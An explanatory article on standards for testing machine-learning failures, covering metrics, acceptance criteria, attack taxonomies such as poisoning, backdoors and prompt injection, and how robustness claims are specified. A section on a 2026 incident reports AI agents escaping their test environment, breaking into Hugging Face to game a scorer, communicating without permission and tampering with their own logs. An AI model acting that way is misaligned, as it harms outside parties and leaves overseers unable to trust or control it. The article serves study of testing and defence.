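# Standards for testing intentional and unintentional failures of machine-learning systems

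## What a test standard is, and where the call for one came from

Machine learning is a way of making software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such software to read scans, banks use it to spot fraud, and armed forces use it to sort surveillance images. It can fail because somebody attacks it, because it is used in conditions its developers didn't build it for, or because it gets an ordinary case wrong. A test standard is a published document that specifies how to check for such failures and, in its fullest form, how good the result has to be. In 2021 advisers to the US government asked for standards covering both deliberate and accidental failures. Much of the difficulty in writing such standards is deciding when a system has done well enough.

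### Why nobody can check a learned model line by line

A program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays is built around a model, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect X-rays that doctors have already labelled, called the training data. They then run a procedure, usually gradient descent, that compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Afterwards they run the model on the test data, which are labelled X-rays kept out of training, because a model can give the right answers for X-rays it was trained on and still do badly on new ones.

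Conventional software comes with a specification. A payroll program's specification states how much tax to deduct at each level of income, and a tester can check the code rule by rule. Nobody can write such rules for recognizing pneumonia from the pixels of a medical image, which is largely why developers train a model instead. They have a purpose and a set of examples. The finished model consists of long columns of numbers, and no line stands for a particular clinical sign.

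In machine-learning systems, data largely takes the place of a specification. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, say the data matters as much as the code and want developers to track versions of both. They also observe that analysis seldom predicts how well an AI system performs, so people mostly find out by experiment. But an experiment only shows how the model performed on certain inputs. Horvitz and colleagues therefore want test data that represents the setting where the system will be used, with realistic variations added, and they warn in a note that test data may fall short of this.

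The US Department of Defense (2025) says in a guidebook for its own test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot justify very high levels of confidence in any system. The engineering tradition they describe also requires a thorough understanding of the system, which is hard to get from a model's learned parameters.

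### Test, metric, acceptance criterion, standard

Suppose a hospital runs the X-ray program on 1,000 images from outside the training data, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. The program flags 90 of those 100 patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones. The test is the procedure of running the program on these images and comparing its answers with the diagnoses.

A metric is the quantity the hospital computes from the outcome, and it can choose from several. The program was right on 945 of 1,000 images, an accuracy of 94.5%. It missed 10% of the patients with pneumonia (the false negative rate) and raised a false alarm for 5% of the others (the false positive rate). Accuracy is a poor metric here because a program that never flagged anybody would reach 90% on the same images while missing every case.

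The acceptance criterion is the measured value, fixed before the test, that decides between pass and fail. With the same test result, the program fails if the hospital set a limit of 8 missed cases in 100 and passes if it set a limit of 12. Anyone who picks the limit after seeing the result can always choose one that the program passes.

The hospital cannot determine which limit is right by collecting more data. The program scores each image, and someone decides how high the score must be for the image to be flagged. Lowering that threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. Horvitz and colleagues point out that, in medical systems generally, a missed case means late treatment or none, while a false alarm can lead to costly and dangerous treatment for an illness the patient does not have. They treat setting such thresholds as a value judgement, and they want developers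 to record which error rates they consider acceptable.

A standard is a document that may settle all of these matters or hardly any. *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, takes its definition of a standard from a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under that definition, a standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, rests on consensus, and has the approval of a recognised body. It doesn't have to include a test or a number. In the United States, private-sector committees write most standards, and compliance is voluntary unless a federal agency puts a standard into a regulation or a purchase contract.

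Four kinds of document are easy to confuse, because all of them go by the name of standard.

| Kind | What it settles | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | What words mean | ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts, a working draft in 2019 | How to test anything |
| Process | Which steps an organisation takes | IEEE P7000, a model process for handling ethical concerns during design, in development in 2019 | How well the system performs |
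| Test method | The procedure, and usually the metric | NIST's test methods for emergency-response robots | How good a result has to be |
| Performance requirement | The value a system must reach on a named metric | The hospital's limit of 8 missed cases in 100 (invented) | How the developer gets there |

A company could follow a process standard fully and still sell a program that misses a third of all pneumonia cases. A test method can be useful even without a pass mark. NIST, for example, developed tests and metrics for ground and aerial robots, and in 2019 the standards organisation ASTM International was turning them into standards. They are meant to let people compare robot models in numbers. Buyers use the comparisons to choose a machine, and each buyer can decide how much capability is enough.

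When a standard does contain requirements, NIST prefers performance-based ones to prescriptive ones because they leave developers free to use different techniques. For the X-ray program, a performance-based requirement would cap the share of missed cases, while a prescriptive one might specify how many images to train on. Performance-based requirements only help if there is a metric that people trust. There are plenty of such metrics for accuracy on a fixed set of images, but it is much less clear what to measure for resistance to an inventive attacker.

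### The request

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) urged the Defense Department to establish a testing framework for AI, and included the first version of a set of practices called the "Key Considerations". The Commission delivered its final report in March 2021. A month later, Eric Horvitz, the commissioner who had led its work on ethics and responsible AI, published a fuller version of the practices with three co-authors.

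The request appears in that April 2021 edition, in a list of future work on system performance. Horvitz and colleagues wrote that, in the near term, agencies needed guidance on "standards for testing intentional and unintentional failure modes". They also asked for exemplar datasets for benchmarks, robustness tests and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). They wanted someone to define what makes AI data good and how closely a training environment must match the real one. They did not propose a metric or a pass mark.

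The request seems to have been added late. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (abridged version, July 2020) already distinguishes intentional from unintentional failures. Its lists of future work on engineering and performance mention audit-trail standards and better metrics, but not standards for testing failure modes.

In a footnote to the 2021 edition, Horvitz and colleagues interpret that year's defence authorisation act, which widened NIST's mission, as giving the agency authority to provide guidance on testing. Elsewhere they note that the same section of the act required NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. On their reading, the act permits NIST to write test standards but does not require it to.

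A failure mode is a way in which a system can produce a wrong or harmful result. A failure is intentional if a person or system was trying to cause it, and unintentional otherwise. Horvitz and colleagues took this division from earlier work, including a 2019 taxonomy by Microsoft and Harvard researchers. Their examples of intentional failure include poisoning, where an attacker contaminates the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker recovers hidden features of the model through careful queries. Their examples of unintentional failure include reward hacking, where a system satisfies the literal goal its designers set but defeats their intent, and unexpected results when AI systems that developers tested separately start to interact.

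Their testing advice differs for the two kinds of failure. For intentional failure, they recommend an offensive posture, with "creative and persistent attacks" on systems and organisations, and teams dedicated to breaking a system and making it violate its rules. The abridged text of 2020 includes the dedicated teams but doesn't call for creativity or persistence. For unintentional failure, both versions recommend testing against "a thorough list of realistic conditions" in which people expect the system to operate.

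Testers can work through a finite list of conditions, report which ones they covered, and repeat the test next year on a new version. A persistent attack has no natural stopping point, and its outcome depends on who is attacking and for how long, so two competent teams could report different results on the same system. However, somebody has to think of the conditions on the list first, and the word "thorough" doesn't specify when the list is complete.

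The two categories also overlap in places. Under unintentional failure, Horvitz and colleagues tell agencies to consider how a security vulnerability in a bought-in component could affect the larger system, and to keep an inventory of such components. Such a vulnerability matters mainly because someone may exploit it, so the item would fit at least as well under intentional failure.

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, leaves officials to decide how good a test result must be, asking them "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The commissioners judged existing ways of testing insufficient, called for "an entirely new type", and wanted NIST to supply and regularly update standards, metrics and tools. *AI Accidents*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also urges investment in AI standards and testing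 capacity.

### What looked ready to standardise in 2019

NIST had reviewed the state of AI standards before the Commission made its request. A February 2019 executive order called for a plan for federal work on AI standards, and NIST submitted one that August, after a public request for information and a workshop. The plan divided the field into nine areas. Some approved standards existed in every area except trustworthiness, which covered several properties, including accuracy, reliability, resiliency and security.

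The count of eight out of nine makes the field look more mature than it was, because NIST counted standards written for other technologies. Its example for risk management is a general document on information security. NIST's judgement of which areas were ready for new work is more informative. It considered terminology, data, metrics, and methods for performance testing and reporting, among other areas, to be "primed". It judged that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as security, were still in their "formative stages" and needed research first.

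The Commission's request covers both methods that NIST thought ready and methods that it did not. A standard for measuring accuracy on typical inputs would have belonged to the first group, while a standard for testing resistance to attack would have needed security research that NIST thought was missing. Work on standards for robustness, the ability to keep working under changed or hostile conditions, had barely started. The plan lists one ISO/IEC project on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which was a proposal for a technical report that would begin with an overview.

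NIST also warned about timing. A committee that moves too early can produce a standard without enough technical understanding, which then hinders better methods. If it moves too late, existing products are already entrenched. This warning is hard to reconcile with a request for guidance "in the near term", at least for attacks. Metrics remained a weakness after the plan. A later NIST report found that AI standards often lack clear ones, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

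### Three causes to test for

Other divisions of the field exist. CSET, for instance, sorts failures into those of robustness, specification and assurance. For someone designing a test, the cause of the failure is the more useful guide, because it determines what the tester has to bring along. On that basis unintentional failure covers two quite different situations, which leaves three causes in all:

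- **Ordinary error** is an unintentional failure on inputs of the kind the system was built and tested for. The X-ray program misses a faint but typical case of pneumonia. To find out how often this happens, the tester needs more images of the same kind.
- **Distributional shift** is a difference between the inputs or relationships in the development data and those met in use. A second hospital buys the program, has an older scanner and treats younger patients. More images from the first hospital will not reveal the problem, so the tester has to obtain or simulate data from elsewhere.
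- **Attack** is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, through its inputs, its training data, its components or its surroundings. Somebody alters a few pixels so that the program overlooks a diseased lung. Here the tester needs an opponent, human or automated, who studies the system and keeps trying.

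## What makes a failure intentional or unintentional

Testing for attacks separately from ordinary error and distributional shift requires a way to tell them apart. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), whose taxonomy Horvitz and colleagues later drew on, classifies failures by whether anyone was trying to make the system fail. This works for clear cases but misclassifies enough difficult ones that a test standard needs a different criterion, one that a tester can apply without knowing why a failure happened.

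### The 2019 taxonomy

Researchers published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the two years before the taxonomy appeared, not counting work on accidental failures. The taxonomy's five authors wanted one list of both attacks and accidental failures that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could share.

They define a failure as intentional when an "active adversary" causes it by trying to subvert the system for her own ends. The adversary may want a wrong classification, private training data or a copy of the algorithm. A failure is unintentional when the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They list eleven intentional and six unintentional failures, and for each attack they note whether it breaks a conventional rule about who may access the system.

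| Failure | What happens | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Perturbation | An attacker alters an input to get the answer they want | No |
| Poisoning | An attacker contaminates the training data | No |
| Model inversion | An attacker recovers hidden features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | An attacker finds out whether a record was in the training data | No |
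| Model stealing | An attacker rebuilds the model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | An attacker gets the system to do a task it wasn't built for | No |
| Physical adversarial example | An attacker makes a misleading object, such as special eyewear | No |
| Malicious provider | The supplier of a model recovers the customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | An attacker tampers with a model that others download | Yes |
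| Backdoor | A supplier hides behaviour in the model that a trigger sets off | Yes |
| Software dependencies | An attacker exploits an ordinary bug in supporting software | Yes |
| **Unintentional** | | |
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want | |
| Side effects | The system damages its surroundings on the way to its goal | |
| Distributional shift | The system can't cope with an environment unlike the one in its tests | |
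| Natural adversarial examples | An unaltered input fools the system | |
| Common corruptions | The system can't handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images | |
| Incomplete testing | Developers didn't test the system in realistic conditions | |

The definition of unintentional failure fits reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted a program to finish the race, but it learned to collect the same targets repeatedly because they earned points. This was formally correct because the training rewarded points. The definition also fits side effects, which Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate with a borrowed example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way.

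The description "formally correct" doesn't suit the rest of the list. A program that mislabels a photograph because the picture is noisy has given a wrong answer, and so has one that mislabels a natural adversarial example. The example given for distributional shift is game-playing agents that had learned to avoid lava but failed to do so after researchers moved it slightly. Those agents failed at the task as well as behaving unsafely.

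The table has no row for ordinary mistakes. When the X-ray program from the previous section overlooks a typical case of pneumonia, nobody has attacked it, but its answer is wrong. A hospital would probably meet this kind of failure more often than any in the table.

"Incomplete testing" is also an odd entry because it describes what developers did before release, not a behavior of the system that a test could detect. A system that nobody tested in fog may still work well in fog, and if it doesn't, the failure already belongs under distributional shift. A standard can still require testers to cover conditions such as fog.

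The column on access rules records whether each attack violates them, which affects whether an operator could recognise the attack from the logs. The authors see no violation in seven of the eleven attacks. In a perturbation attack, they explain, the attacker prepares the altered image offline and submits it as any legitimate user would. The log entry looks the same as one for an honest customer with a blurry scan. There are also doubts about the four "yes" answers. Whether a supplier who extracts a customer's training data has an authorisation problem may depend on the contract. For exploited software bugs, the authors attribute the violation to a trusted party who misuses their access, but in their example an adversary only sends in a corrupt input.

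Logs can contain hints of intent. In one cited case, researchers copied a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in 10 minutes, and an operator might notice such a burst. But a bank checking a batch of loan applications could produce the same traffic.

### Three lines, six hard cases

At least three criteria can separate intentional from unintentional failures. The first is intent. The second is selection, meaning whether somebody drew the input from a population or searched for it because the system gets it wrong. The third is who could have prevented the failure. All three agree in easy cases. For example, an attacker who tunes the pixels of a scan until the X-ray program overlooks a diseased lung both intends the failure and searches for the input that causes it. In the following cases, the criteria conflict.

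| Case | Was anyone trying to cause it? | Draw or search? | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaltered photograph fools a classifier | Depends on who sent it | Either | The developer |
| Users turn the chatbot Tay abusive | Some users, presumably | Some of each | The developer |
| An assistant obeys a sentence in a harmless document | No | Draw | The developer |
| An attacker waits for fog | Yes | Search, among ordinary conditions | The developer or the operator |
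| A fraudster writes letters with a translation program | The fraud, yes; a failure, no | Neither, as nothing failed | The user, perhaps the developer |
| A game-playing program circles for points | No person was | Search, by the training procedure | Whoever set the reward |

### Going by intent

The usual criterion is still whether someone meant to cause the failure. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate changes designed to mislead a model. They count sensor noise, weather and lighting as non-adversarial because these involve no malicious intent. They add that distributional shift can be adversarial or non-adversarial, since an attacker can cause it on purpose.

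Identical inputs can count as intentional failures in one case and unintentional failures in another, which makes them hard for a tester to classify. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They stress that the input must come from an adversary but need not be special in any way. Nobody can therefore recognise an adversarial example just by looking at it.

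Researchers had shown that someone could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and works every time. Wind can knock it over too. In both cases, the car's camera records the same empty corner, and the car has to cope with the missing sign. Siva Kumar and colleagues reuse this example and list it under incomplete testing, an unintentional failure.

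A harmless document can raise the same problem. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model is summarising a staff handbook that contains the sentence "send a copy of this to every new employee", and the assistant sends the copies. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it can follow a sentence in the document as if it were an instruction from the user. If an outsider had planted the sentence, security specialists would call this prompt injection and treat it as an attack. Here the handbook's author was writing for human readers and did not mean to instruct the assistant, but the weakness and the repair are the same.

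Microsoft's later work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) is inconsistent in how it treats failures caused by innocent inputs. Microsoft (2025) sorted agent failures by their effect. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety failure typically harms users or society. An assistant that leaks a file because of an innocent sentence therefore counts as a security failure, because confidentiality is lost whether or not anyone intended it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes, and six of the seven descriptions require an adversary or a compromised component. One of them, "session context contamination", occurs when an adversary introduces material early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning, so it doesn't cover an honest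 colleague's memo that has the same effect.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, soon began posting abuse. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as poisoning, because the system trained on some of its past conversations, which users had tainted. They note that an attacker only had to be a user of the platform. Some users presumably set out to corrupt the bot, while others may have been joking or just rude. The training made no distinction between them, so knowing their motives would not have helped Microsoft judge how easily the bot could go wrong.

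Misuse involves bad intent but no failure. For example, when a fraudster uses a translation program to put his letters into good French, the program does what it was built to do. In an attack, by contrast, someone makes a system do what it shouldn't. The boundary between misuse and failure depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer claims that the program won't translate fraudulent letters, every such letter it translates is a failure that a tester can count.

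The entry on reprogramming in the 2019 list is close to this boundary. In its hypothetical example, an attacker who wants to open spam accounts sends captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, to an online photo service whose classifier solves them. Whether the classifier has failed depends on what its owner said it would and wouldn't do.

### Going by selection

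Drawing an input means picking it by a rule that doesn't depend on the system's responses, such as taking every tenth scan from a hospital's archive. Searching means keeping or changing inputs because of how the system responds.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, assembled a large set of photographs by searching for ones that image classifiers get wrong. They downloaded pictures from photo-sharing and nature websites and ran them through two classifiers of a common type, ResNet-50. They discarded every picture that the classifiers labelled correctly or whose correct label received more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter. After the researchers thinned out repeated kinds of confusion, 1,452 remained, and they picked 80 clear ones by hand.

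The finished set has 7,500 photographs, none of them altered to mislead a classifier. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% right. DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right. Classifiers of that time usually scored 90% or more on standard photographs of the same 200 kinds of object.

The same dragonfly picture can therefore count in two ways. If a tester draws it at random from the nature website, it is one failure among many successes and helps to estimate an error rate. The filtered set includes it because classifiers fail on it, so a tester cannot work out from the 2% how often an ordinary visitor to the website would get a wrong answer.

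Siva Kumar and colleagues define natural adversarial examples as inputs found through "hard negative mining", which means searching a large pool for cases that a system gets wrong. This is the only entry in their taxonomy whose definition depends on how someone found the failure. They write in their summary that the system fails "owing to" the mining, which confuses finding a failure with causing it.

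An attacker can search for failures in the same way without altering any input. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes the system gets it wrong. Every defence in their survey was vulnerable to this because every one still made some errors on ordinary test data. They found real instances among users of a phone app that detects whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users posted pictures that the app had misclassified, some of them plain photographs of things like a granola bar or a traffic cone. Gilmer and colleagues call these users attackers, though most were probably just having fun. Their motives don't affect the evidence, which is a set of pictures they chose because the app got them wrong.

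An attacker can exploit a system's weakness in natural conditions without changing the system, by waiting for those conditions to occur. Suppose a surveillance camera misses 1% of intruders in clear weather and 30% in fog, and fog covers the site on 2% of days (all three figures are invented). The camera misses about 1.6% of intruders who arrive on random days (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%), but 30% of those who wait for fog. The average over all days therefore doesn't describe the risk from intruders who choose the day.

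Gilmer and colleagues complicate this distinction by observing that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model amounts to a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample. A spammer who sends the same tricks to every mail filter has created such a distribution, while one who tries out wordings against a particular filter is searching. By this reasoning, the 7,500 photographs were the result of a search on ResNet-50 but a fixed collection for DenseNet-121, which failed on nearly all of them even though nobody had fitted them to it. Testers who use such a collection should therefore report which model the search ran on, since failures can carry over from one model to another.

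Some attack researchers try to keep natural errors out of their counts. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge adversarial images, calls for starting with images that the model under attack easily gets right, so that attackers get no credit for errors the model would have made anyway. Any failure that follows is then due to the attack. This approach is sensible for comparing attack methods, but it is less suited to judging how safe a system is because it leaves out the successes that take an attacker the least effort.

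The boat-racing program's failure is harder to classify. Nobody searched for inputs that would break the program, and it failed while playing an ordinary game. But its training searched for the way of playing that earned the most points, and found one that scored well without racing as intended. A tester who runs the finished program on the ordinary game sees the failure at once, so sampling ordinary inputs is enough to detect it. If a loophole appears only in rare situations, the tester may have to search for them.

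### Going by who could have prevented it

After a failure, the most practical question is often who could have prevented it. For the sentence in the handbook, this question is more useful than asking about intent, because the developer has to keep the assistant from following instructions in documents whether they were planted or innocent. The same question helps with Tay, since no individual user could have kept the bot from learning abuse, but Microsoft could have chosen not to train it on unfiltered conversations.

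Asking who could have prevented a failure hardly separates intentional failures from unintentional ones. The developer appears in five of the table's six rows, and the remaining row lists whoever set the reward, who is usually also the developer. Attackers could always have prevented their own attacks by not carrying them out. Testers also need to know a failure's cause to identify who could have prevented it, but they don't know the cause in advance and sometimes never find it.

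### When the system has goals of its own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Many of these agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

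Observers have struggled to name the event. OpenAI (2026) first announced it as a "security incident during model evaluation". Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the phrase "accidental attack", which combines both halves of the 2019 taxonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and that a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By late August, OpenAI was describing dangerous actions "that no human directed" and listing reward hacking among the causes.

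Neither of the 2019 definitions fits this incident. The definition of an intentional failure is about subverting a machine-learning system, but the agents, if they count as the adversary, broke into a company's servers. The definition of an unintentional failure requires a formally correct outcome, which this wasn't. According to OpenAI, the effort didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer lacked the check they were trying to get around.

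The agents' intent is also unclear. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they believed it would help the group's research into cheating. So an agent can apparently do something it has itself described as wrong while not aiming to do damage. A yes-or-no label for intent does not distinguish between knowingly doing wrong and aiming to do damage.

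The evidence for this is mostly the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, and whether such text reveals an intention is open to dispute. The agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions they point out.

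Asking who could have prevented the intrusion gives too many answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, so better security there might have stopped them too.

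The goal-directed conduct of AI systems can be classified without adding a third category to intentional and unintentional failure. The case for a third category is that such a system acts like an attacker towards everything around it, while for its developer it is a product that has gone wrong. But both descriptions can be true, because they are about different systems under test.

For Hugging Face this was an attack, and its defenders had much the same job as they would against human intruders. The same holds for OpenAI's test environment and its scorer. Anyone who tests them has to assume an opponent that looks for gaps, and that opponent may be the model the environment is supposed to contain.

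For the model, the incident was an unintentional failure because no person was trying to cause it, and a tester can measure how often such a failure happens under stated conditions. OpenAI's findings suggest that task difficulty is one condition that matters. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A tester could include unsolvable tasks and count how often an agent oversteps its limits. OpenAI did something similar afterwards and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. The result therefore applies to a model together with its settings and safeguards.

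Goal-directed systems pose a problem for testing that a dragonfly classifier doesn't. OpenAI found that the agents often reasoned about how the scorer would grade them. A system that does this may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, so a rate measured in the laboratory could be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. This would make the measurement less reliable, but it would still be the same kind of test.

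### The line a tester can use

According to The Decoder, METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI took five weeks to go from its first announcement to its full account. A tester who had to establish intent before choosing a method could not start. The question also makes little sense in a laboratory, where testers stage every attack as part of their job.

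Selection is different because testers choose the inputs themselves, so they can write down beforehand whether they will sample inputs from a population or search for failures. If they sample, they name the population and the sampling rule, and the result is an estimated failure rate for that population. If they search, they record where the search started, what information from the system's responses it could use, and how much effort it took. The result is a list of the failures found with that effort, or a report that none were found.

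The distinction between draws and searches covers all three causes from the previous section. Draws test for ordinary error and distributional shift, and a search stands in for an attacker. A search doesn't always indicate harmful intent, since a developer may also search for hard cases to improve a product. But an attacker could run the same search and find the same failures, so failures found by either belong in the same part of the test report.

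A tester would try the office assistant on a sample of everyday company documents to measure how often it obeys a sentence it should only have read, and would also search for effective wordings to find out what an outsider could get it to do. For the camera in fog, the tester only has to report the miss rate separately for each kind of weather, so that a reader can see what an intruder gains by waiting for fog. The tester would leave out the fraudster's letters unless the developer has promised that the program refuses them.

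One objection is that real use is a mixture. Ian Goodfellow, who is among the authors of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, set out a separate view there. He thinks it unrealistic in most cases to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is. Developers should estimate actual conditions and weigh the two accordingly. If attackers are behind a share *p* of the inputs, the overall error rate is

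(1 − *p*) × (error rate without an attacker) + *p* × (error rate under attack).

In an example from the paper, a model with a particular defence was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using a specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The formula is a good way to choose between two models, but it requires a value for *p*, which attackers can change. If people learn that a system is easy to fool, more of them will try. The formula also requires the two error rates, so somebody has to measure each one first. A test standard can require both measurements and leave the weighting to whoever knows where the system will run.

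## What a failure-mode test has to specify

After deciding whether to draw test cases or search for them, a tester still has to decide what to run them on, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. A robustness claim records these decisions by stating which system keeps which behaviour, to what degree and under what conditions. Suppose a car maker says its road-sign recogniser, which reads speed limits through a camera and shows them to the driver, is "robust to fog". Nobody can test this claim, because the car maker hasn't said how thick the fog may be, how many signs the car may miss, or whether the claim covers the whole car or only the model inside it.

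### Robustness of what, and to what

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, break robustness down into four elements. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes that matter, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. For the recogniser, the target could be the share of signs it reads correctly, the modifier the visibility, the domain everything from 200 metres down to 50, and the tolerance two percentage points. In slightly simplified notation, their definition is

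d(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*.

Here *T* is the target, *M* the modifier, *D* the domain, α the tolerance, and d the distance between two values of the target. do(*M* = *m*) means that someone sets the modifier to *m*. If the car reads 98% of signs in clear weather, it has to read at least 96% at every visibility in the range.

Because of the words "for every", a single visibility at which the car reads only 90% of signs disproves the claim, even if such fog is rare. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with estimates of uncertainty, in which an unlikely scenario has little effect. A tester can only try some of the visibilities, so a pass doesn't prove that the claim holds for the values in between.

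The formula also compares the car only with itself, so a recogniser that reads 60% of signs in both clear weather and fog meets any tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance on ordinary data as a precondition for asking about robustness. A standard could require the recogniser to pass an error test on ordinary data first, or it could directly cap the number of signs missed in fog.

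They also argue that a claim covering all conditions makes little sense, because every model does worse in some circumstances. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds such a claim in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks that European standards bodies have adopted. The ISO/IEC report describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances.

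Tamponi and colleagues want an account that developers can use to comply with EU law. They reduce the matter to two questions. "Robustness of what" asks which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and "robustness to what" asks which disturbances the system has to withstand. Three "contextual drivers" help to answer the second question:

- The use case covers the task and the surroundings. Drivers use the recogniser outdoors and at speed, and strangers can reach the signs.
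- The data determine what form a disturbance takes. In pictures it may be blur or fog, and in text it may be typing errors or substituted words.
- The model matters because designs differ in what upsets them. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can raise accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images to show how much depends on context. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier with six attacks at three strengths each. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how much worse the classifier became at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but only the kidney cancer team reported an attack success rate.

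The two teams in this comparison may have tested for less than their systems need. The kidney researchers trained and tested on images from different sources, so their classifier also faced a distributional shift, and somebody could tamper with a chest X-ray. A standard that lets developers work out the relevant disturbances from the context should at least require them to justify leaving out ordinary error, shift or attack.

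The kidney study also included two training methods meant to make the model more robust, which Tamponi and colleagues list together with the attacks. Freiesleben and Grote more carefully distinguish testing a fixed model from improving it, which produces a new model. A developer who retrains a model after a failed test therefore has to start testing again.

### The parts of a testable claim

A failure-mode test has to specify nine things: the system under test, the behaviour that must hold, the conditions under which it must hold, how the tester chooses test cases, the metric, the acceptance criterion, the level of confidence, the tester's access to the system, and the changes that would invalidate the result.

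A test has to specify the system under test because a model and the product around it can fail at very different rates. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes a memory feature common in commercial sign-recognition systems. Once the car has detected a sign, it typically keeps the result until it has passed the sign. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the system at every moment when a detection could trigger the memory. As an invented example, suppose that stickers hide a sign from the model in 90% of camera frames, that 20 frames could trigger the memory, and that the results in each frame are independent. The attack on the car then succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of passes.

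The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign fools the model in 5% of frames, the car detects it at least once in about 64% of 20-frame passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real frames resemble one another, so the actual differences between per-frame and per-pass rates would be smaller. But a tester who reports only the model's figures would overstate the danger from the stickers and understate the danger from the fake sign.

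The description of the behaviour has to cover cases where the system gives no answer. Freiesleben and Grote mention a program for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during its development. In clinics in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Anyone who counted only the graded images would have missed the problem. A speed-limit recogniser that goes blank in fog never displays a wrong limit there. If a blank display doesn't count as a failure, the car maker can pass the test by making the software go blank more often.

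If a claim doesn't name its conditions, buyers may assume it covers more than the tester examined. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress that evidence about one kind of change doesn't apply to every other kind. In their example of a proper claim, a classifier keeps a specified accuracy when the images contain random noise of a stated severity. The same classifier might still fail on blurred images. For an attack, the conditions include a threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do).

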